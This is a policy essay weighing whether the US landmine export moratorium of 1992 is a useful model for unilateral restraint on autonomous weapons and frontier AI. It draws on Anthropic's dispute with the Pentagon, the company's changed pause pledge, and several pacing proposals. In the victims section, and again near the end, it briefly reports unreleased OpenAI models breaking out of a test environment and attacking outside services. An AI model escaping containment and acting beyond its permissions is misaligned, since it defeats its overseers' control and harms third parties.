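The clearest recent case of restraint on autonomous weapons comes from Anthropic, a company that sold its Claude models to the American military but kept contract terms barring their use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion.

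Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed how much the company already did for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The company objected to mass surveillance on principle, but his objection to autonomous weapons was practical. According to a copy of the statement, he thought that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current AI was too unreliable to power them, and he had offered to help the Pentagon make it more reliable. Anthropic's position on these weapons was therefore a moratorium with a condition for ending it.

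The Pentagon responded to the restriction on 3 March, when Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in its systems a supply chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, far more than the United States gave up by banning landmine exports.

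Courts have since divided over whether the government acted lawfully. Hegseth had issued two designations under different laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

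Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law addressed (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic petitioned the court over the ruling on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

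With the 1992 landmine moratorium, Congress limited what Americans could sell to foreigners, and no foreign buyer could punish Congress for it. In this dispute, by contrast, Anthropic limited what its own government could do with a product it was buying, and most of the harm to Anthropic came from the government's reaction.

It is unclear whether another company followed Anthropic. On the day of Hegseth's deadline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified networks. He said it included a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. If the terms are as strict as Anthropic's, OpenAI was supporting the same limits, but otherwise the Pentagon found a less restrictive supplier.

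### The promise to pause

On the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic gave up a different commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out the safeguards the company would need before its models became more capable. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The promise was a unilateral restraint because it did not depend on what competitors did, and it covered the company's main business.

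Version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. TIME also reported that Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it considered itself the leader of the race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant.

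Other companies did imitate Anthropic's original policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own safety frameworks within about eight months, and GovAI writes that such frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. But companies could copy the procedures without stopping anything, much as countries with no landmine exports could declare a moratorium. The more demanding part of Anthropic's policy, its promise to stop even if competitors did not, lasted less than two and a half years. Anthropic ended it because the industry had not reached the consensus the company had hoped for.

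Amodei still wants AI development to slow down, and the question since February has been how to coordinate a slowdown. In September he argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it making models safe, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026).

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. No company would pass a limit without showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text.

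Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on that measure and offered to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he also objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it.

Altman and Brockman's plan is closer to the US position in Oslo in 1997 than to the 1992 moratorium, because it doesn't require any company to hold back before the others agree to do the same.

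## Do the conditions that helped the landmine moratorium hold for AI?

Most of the conditions that helped the landmine moratorium do not hold for AI. The United States gave up almost nothing by banning landmine exports, and landmines were easy to define, had no civilian use and visibly maimed people. A ban on exporting autonomous weapons would share some of these advantages. The United States would give up far more by renouncing the weapons themselves or holding back the most advanced "frontier" AI models, and other countries would find it harder to check that it had done so. The case for acting first is therefore strongest for narrow limits that would be worth having even if no other country followed.

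### Cost against influence

A simple inequality sets out the argument for acting first. Restraint pays if:

**C < D + Δp × B**

C is what the actor gives up. D is the harm its own exports or use would have done, minus any harm rivals do by filling the gap. Δp is the added chance that others follow, and B is the benefit if they do. The formula is an illustration made for this comparison, and none of the writers discussed below uses it.

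For landmines, C was only about $266,000 a year, based on figures in the U.S. Code of $98,000 in commercial licences and about $168,000 in Pentagon sales. D was probably small too, because buyers could turn to dozens of other producing countries. Suppose D was zero, and wider moratoria would have saved 100 people a year from death or injury, with a value of $1 million per person. B would then be $100 million a year, and the moratorium would have been worth its cost if it raised the chance of others following by just 0.3 percentage points. The values for B are invented, but C was so low that almost any plausible values would lead to the same conclusion.

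C can be much larger for AI chips. Nvidia's data centre business took in $107.6 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that rate, it takes in the landmine figure of $266,000 about every 20 seconds, without adjusting for inflation. Both figures are revenue from products whose export Washington controls. However, the landmine figure covers a whole country's foreign sales of one weapon, while Nvidia's covers one company's worldwide sales of general-purpose chips, including sales to American customers.

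Revenue also overstates the loss, since a company that stops exporting saves production costs and may find buyers at home. But at Nvidia's overall gross margin of 74.8 percent, losing a tenth of those data centre sales would still cost it about $8 billion in gross profit a quarter. Its forecast of $130 billion in total revenue for the next quarter already assumes no sales of data centre computing products to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A ban like the 1992 law would close every other foreign market too.

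For frontier models, D is hard to estimate. If an American company stops building a dangerous model, it prevents the harm only until a rival builds a similar one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. An American halt that China ignored might therefore mainly delay the danger. The delay would still help if governments and companies used the time to prepare.

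For AI, Δp could even be negative, because a rival might see a halt as its chance to overtake. By contrast, nobody had much to gain by capturing a $266,000 landmine trade. Δp also depends on C, because a sacrifice as small as the American one in 1992 persuades few people.

### Comparing the conditions

The entries in the table are judgements based on the evidence and arguments that follow it.

| Condition | Landmine exports, 1992 | Exports of autonomous weapons | Use by one's own forces | Frontier AI models |
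|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $266,000 a year | Lost arms sales, including to allies | New plans and replacement weapons | Potentially many billions of dollars |
| Military value given up | Almost none | Little, except through weaker allies | High | High |
| Visible victims | Tens of thousands | Hard to identify | Hard to identify | Recorded incidents, mostly less visible |
| Clear definition | Yes | Partly | Partly | Only through measures such as computing power |
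| Civilian uses | None | Many for the parts and software | Many for the parts and software | Most uses are civilian |
| Ease of checking | Fairly easy | Shipments visible, software hidden | Very hard | Easy for release, hard for development |
| Organised campaign | Just starting | Since 2013 | Since 2013 | Recent, partly led by AI company staff |

### Cost and military value

According to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth 2022), the success of arms control depends on how much states want it and whether they can carry it out. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible they think it is. They then need a clear rule, the ability to follow it and check that others do, and the agreement of enough countries. This account builds on the work of the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the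 most important factor.

Medieval popes banned the use of crossbows against Christians, but armies adopted them anyway because they worked. The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has held, partly because armies may still use lasers that temporarily dazzle an enemy.

The 1992 moratorium hardly tested this factor, because American forces could keep using mines. An export ban on autonomous weapons would likewise not weaken the exporter's own forces, but its allies would have to do without the weapons, and other customers could buy them elsewhere. Zając (2022), in *Beyond Deadlock*, points out that China endorsed a ban on using autonomous weapons while developing drones with significant autonomous capabilities and advertising them for export.

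Giving up the use of a weapon is much harder. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Lena Trabucco argues that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. Zając tries to limit what armies would give up by proposing renewable moratoria on particular kinds of autonomous weapon, including those that target people. Armies could still use autonomous weapons against tanks, warships and aircraft, which he thinks would preserve most of the military advantage.

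The Ottawa Treaty similarly banned anti-personnel mines but left anti-vehicle mines lawful. Russia sends soldiers ahead on foot in Ukraine, which suggests that giving up anti-personnel mines could be a greater military disadvantage than Zając expected.

Frontier AI has both military and economic value. Scharre and Lamberth compare AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine, and think a ban on all military AI would be as unworkable as a ban on industrial technology in nineteenth-century armies. In 2022, they thought it was unclear whether research using very large amounts of computing power was worth its cost. Nvidia's sales show that its customers now think the computing power is worth buying.

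### Victims and campaigners

Kamnerdrat (2026) argues in *From Landmines to Algorithms* that the campaign against autonomous weapons is weaker than the landmine campaign was. The paper, by a master's student at Peking University, compares the campaign with the Ottawa Treaty negotiations and does not discuss the 1992 law. In the 1990s, campaigners challenged governments' claims about the military need for mines and used field data from Cambodia to show that most casualties were civilians. They also helped friendly governments draft the treaty. In France, Handicap International stirred enough public anger to move the government towards a ban.

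By contrast, Kamnerdrat describes the harm from autonomous weapons as still anticipated, which lets opponents dismiss warnings as futuristic. The campaigners also disagree among themselves. Their leaders pressed academics and roboticists to drop arguments about arms races and focus on protecting civilians, which alienated some of the experts. As of February 2026, the campaign had not persuaded any permanent member of the UN Security Council to move the talks out of the CCW.

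Victims of AI weapons may remain hard to identify for longer than Kamnerdrat implies. A mine leaves a recognisable injury and often fragments that identify its maker. After a drone strike, survivors may be unable to tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

Frontier AI has a growing record of incidents. Finke cites a database that counted 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes how unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. These cases worry specialists, but they are less likely to move the public than the sight of a child who has lost a leg to a landmine.

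In the same month, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter about the automation of AI research, in which AI systems increasingly do the work of building their successors. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing this automation. They know the technology firsthand, whereas the landmine campaigners had to win recognition as experts. But they asked for a way to slow down together and did not ask their employers to stop before others did.

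### Definitions, civilian uses and checking

Scharre and Lamberth find that simple rules tend to last longest because each side knows what the other has promised. "No gas" is one such rule. The Ottawa Treaty also looks simple, although its drafters put the complications into the definition of a mine. A "no AI" rule would be much vaguer.

Trabucco writes that autonomous weapons have no universally accepted definition. September's UN text should reduce the problem, but governments will still have to decide how to classify a weapon that a software update can make autonomous. For weapons technology that is still developing, Scharre and Lamberth recommend rules about what a weapon is intended to do, because technical details soon go out of date.

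Finke assumes a cap on the computing power a developer may use to train a frontier model. A cap is precise, but models would keep improving under it through better data and algorithms. The Institute for Progress would instead set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety work or useful applications. Such thresholds target the danger more directly, but nobody has yet worked out where to set them.

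AI's civilian uses make the choice harder. When Congress stopped landmine exports, no hospital or factory lost anything it needed. Zając notes that a terrorist could turn a delivery drone into a crude autonomous weapon with ordinary parts, so a ban limited to military products would miss some dangerous products, while a wider ban would hurt legitimate trade. The Institute for Progress warns that slower progress in frontier AI could delay new medicines and economic growth. Those losses belong in C, and if other countries followed, their losses would reduce B.

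Checking compliance is difficult because an autonomous missile can look exactly like an ordinary one. Even if inspectors examined its software, the owner could change it after they left. Scharre and Lamberth discuss one way around this, which is to ban everything with a certain visible feature, such as all small armed drones. Cold War treaties did something similar by banning whole classes of missile, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. Such a broad ban makes cheating easier to spot, but armies would also have to give up drones that people control.

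*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five international security arrangements and concludes that checking compliance is essential. It cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning. The convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it.

Verification matters for a unilateral halt too, because rivals must believe that the leader has stopped. They can see whether a company has released a new model, but they can't easily see what it is training in its own data centres. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to start building verification tools now, including a data centre where outsiders can verify what happens inside.

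### The case for acting first

A country that has already stopped a practice can ask others to stop without hypocrisy, as American diplomats did with landmine exports in 1993. Scharre and Lamberth describe two other cases. In 1972 the United States gave up using the environment as a weapon, for example by altering the weather, and the Senate called for a treaty, which governments concluded in 1977. In 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles and said it wanted this to become an international norm.

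The 1972 decision is the more encouraging precedent because a treaty later banned the same thing. But armies did not depend on environmental weapons, so other governments gave up little by agreeing to it.

A more ambitious argument is that American restraint would make China less afraid. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that the United States use its lead to make the first credible commitments towards a moratorium. If China were sure that America was not building superintelligence, it would have less reason to race or consider a preventive attack.

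This assumes that fear drives China's AI programme more than profit or ambition does, and that America could prove it had stopped. China may also doubt American motives. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats Anthropic's 2026 call for a global pause as the latest step in a longer effort that includes policy advocacy.

Some restraint may be worthwhile whatever rivals do. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that a freeze on AI development fails as soon as one side suspects the other of cheating, while keeping humans in charge of lethal decisions benefits each side whatever the other does. If so, D is larger than C in the inequality for keeping humans in charge, and this restraint is worthwhile even if Δp is zero.

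One objection is that an army that waits for human approval may lose to a faster one. This is a serious concern in air defence, where seconds matter, but a much weaker one for nuclear weapons, which Zając and Wallach both think no country has reason to automate.

A time limit can also make restraint less risky. Congress first banned landmine exports for one year and could have let the ban lapse if it had gone badly. Zając similarly prefers renewable moratoria on autonomous weapons, because nobody knows whether engineers will eventually make ones that reliably comply with the laws of war.

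Finke agrees that fixed terms are easy to check and have good precedents, but warns that developers could spend the period preparing to race when it ends. The paper recommends a five-year agreement between countries, with a possible two-year extension. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave on four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. A country acting alone could give itself an even quicker exit, but an easier exit would give rivals less reason to trust its promise.

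### The case against acting first

The main objection to a unilateral AI pause is that rivals would continue. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, according to the Center for American Progress. If American companies stopped for a year and Chinese companies kept their current pace, a seven-month American lead would become a five-month deficit, and Congress took no comparable risk when it passed the landmine export moratorium in 1992.

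Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the competition with China is not really a race and is not worth running. MTS Live's *America First* suggests that slower American releases could slow China too, if Chinese developers improve their models partly by training them on the outputs of American ones. It calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American models. That measurement would show how far a one-sided pause might slow both countries.

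The same article, however, suggests that American companies could keep their lead by continuing to improve models internally while releasing them more slowly. This would limit what rivals could copy but would do little about dangers that arise inside the companies, such as the July break-out at OpenAI.

Many supporters of a pause accept the objection to a unilateral one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined supporter keeps explaining that the proposal is for a mutual pause, while the opponent keeps attacking a unilateral one. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that even an agreement would be wrong. They stress that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is also why a state would hesitate to pause alone.

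A second objection is that a leader who stops loses influence over everyone else. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it dropped its promise to pause. The Institute for Progress says policy should not systematically put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and it wants tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment to lengthen the American lead. On this view, the controls should come first, to allow time for restraint later. But Scharre and Lamberth warn that such controls can push the countries they target to build their own industries, which would leave the United States with less control in the long run.

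The landmine case gives only limited reassurance that a leading AI developer could restrain itself without losing influence. The United States kept its influence in later landmine talks after halting exports in 1992, but that influence had never depended on selling mines. A leading AI developer, by contrast, gets much of its influence from having the best models.
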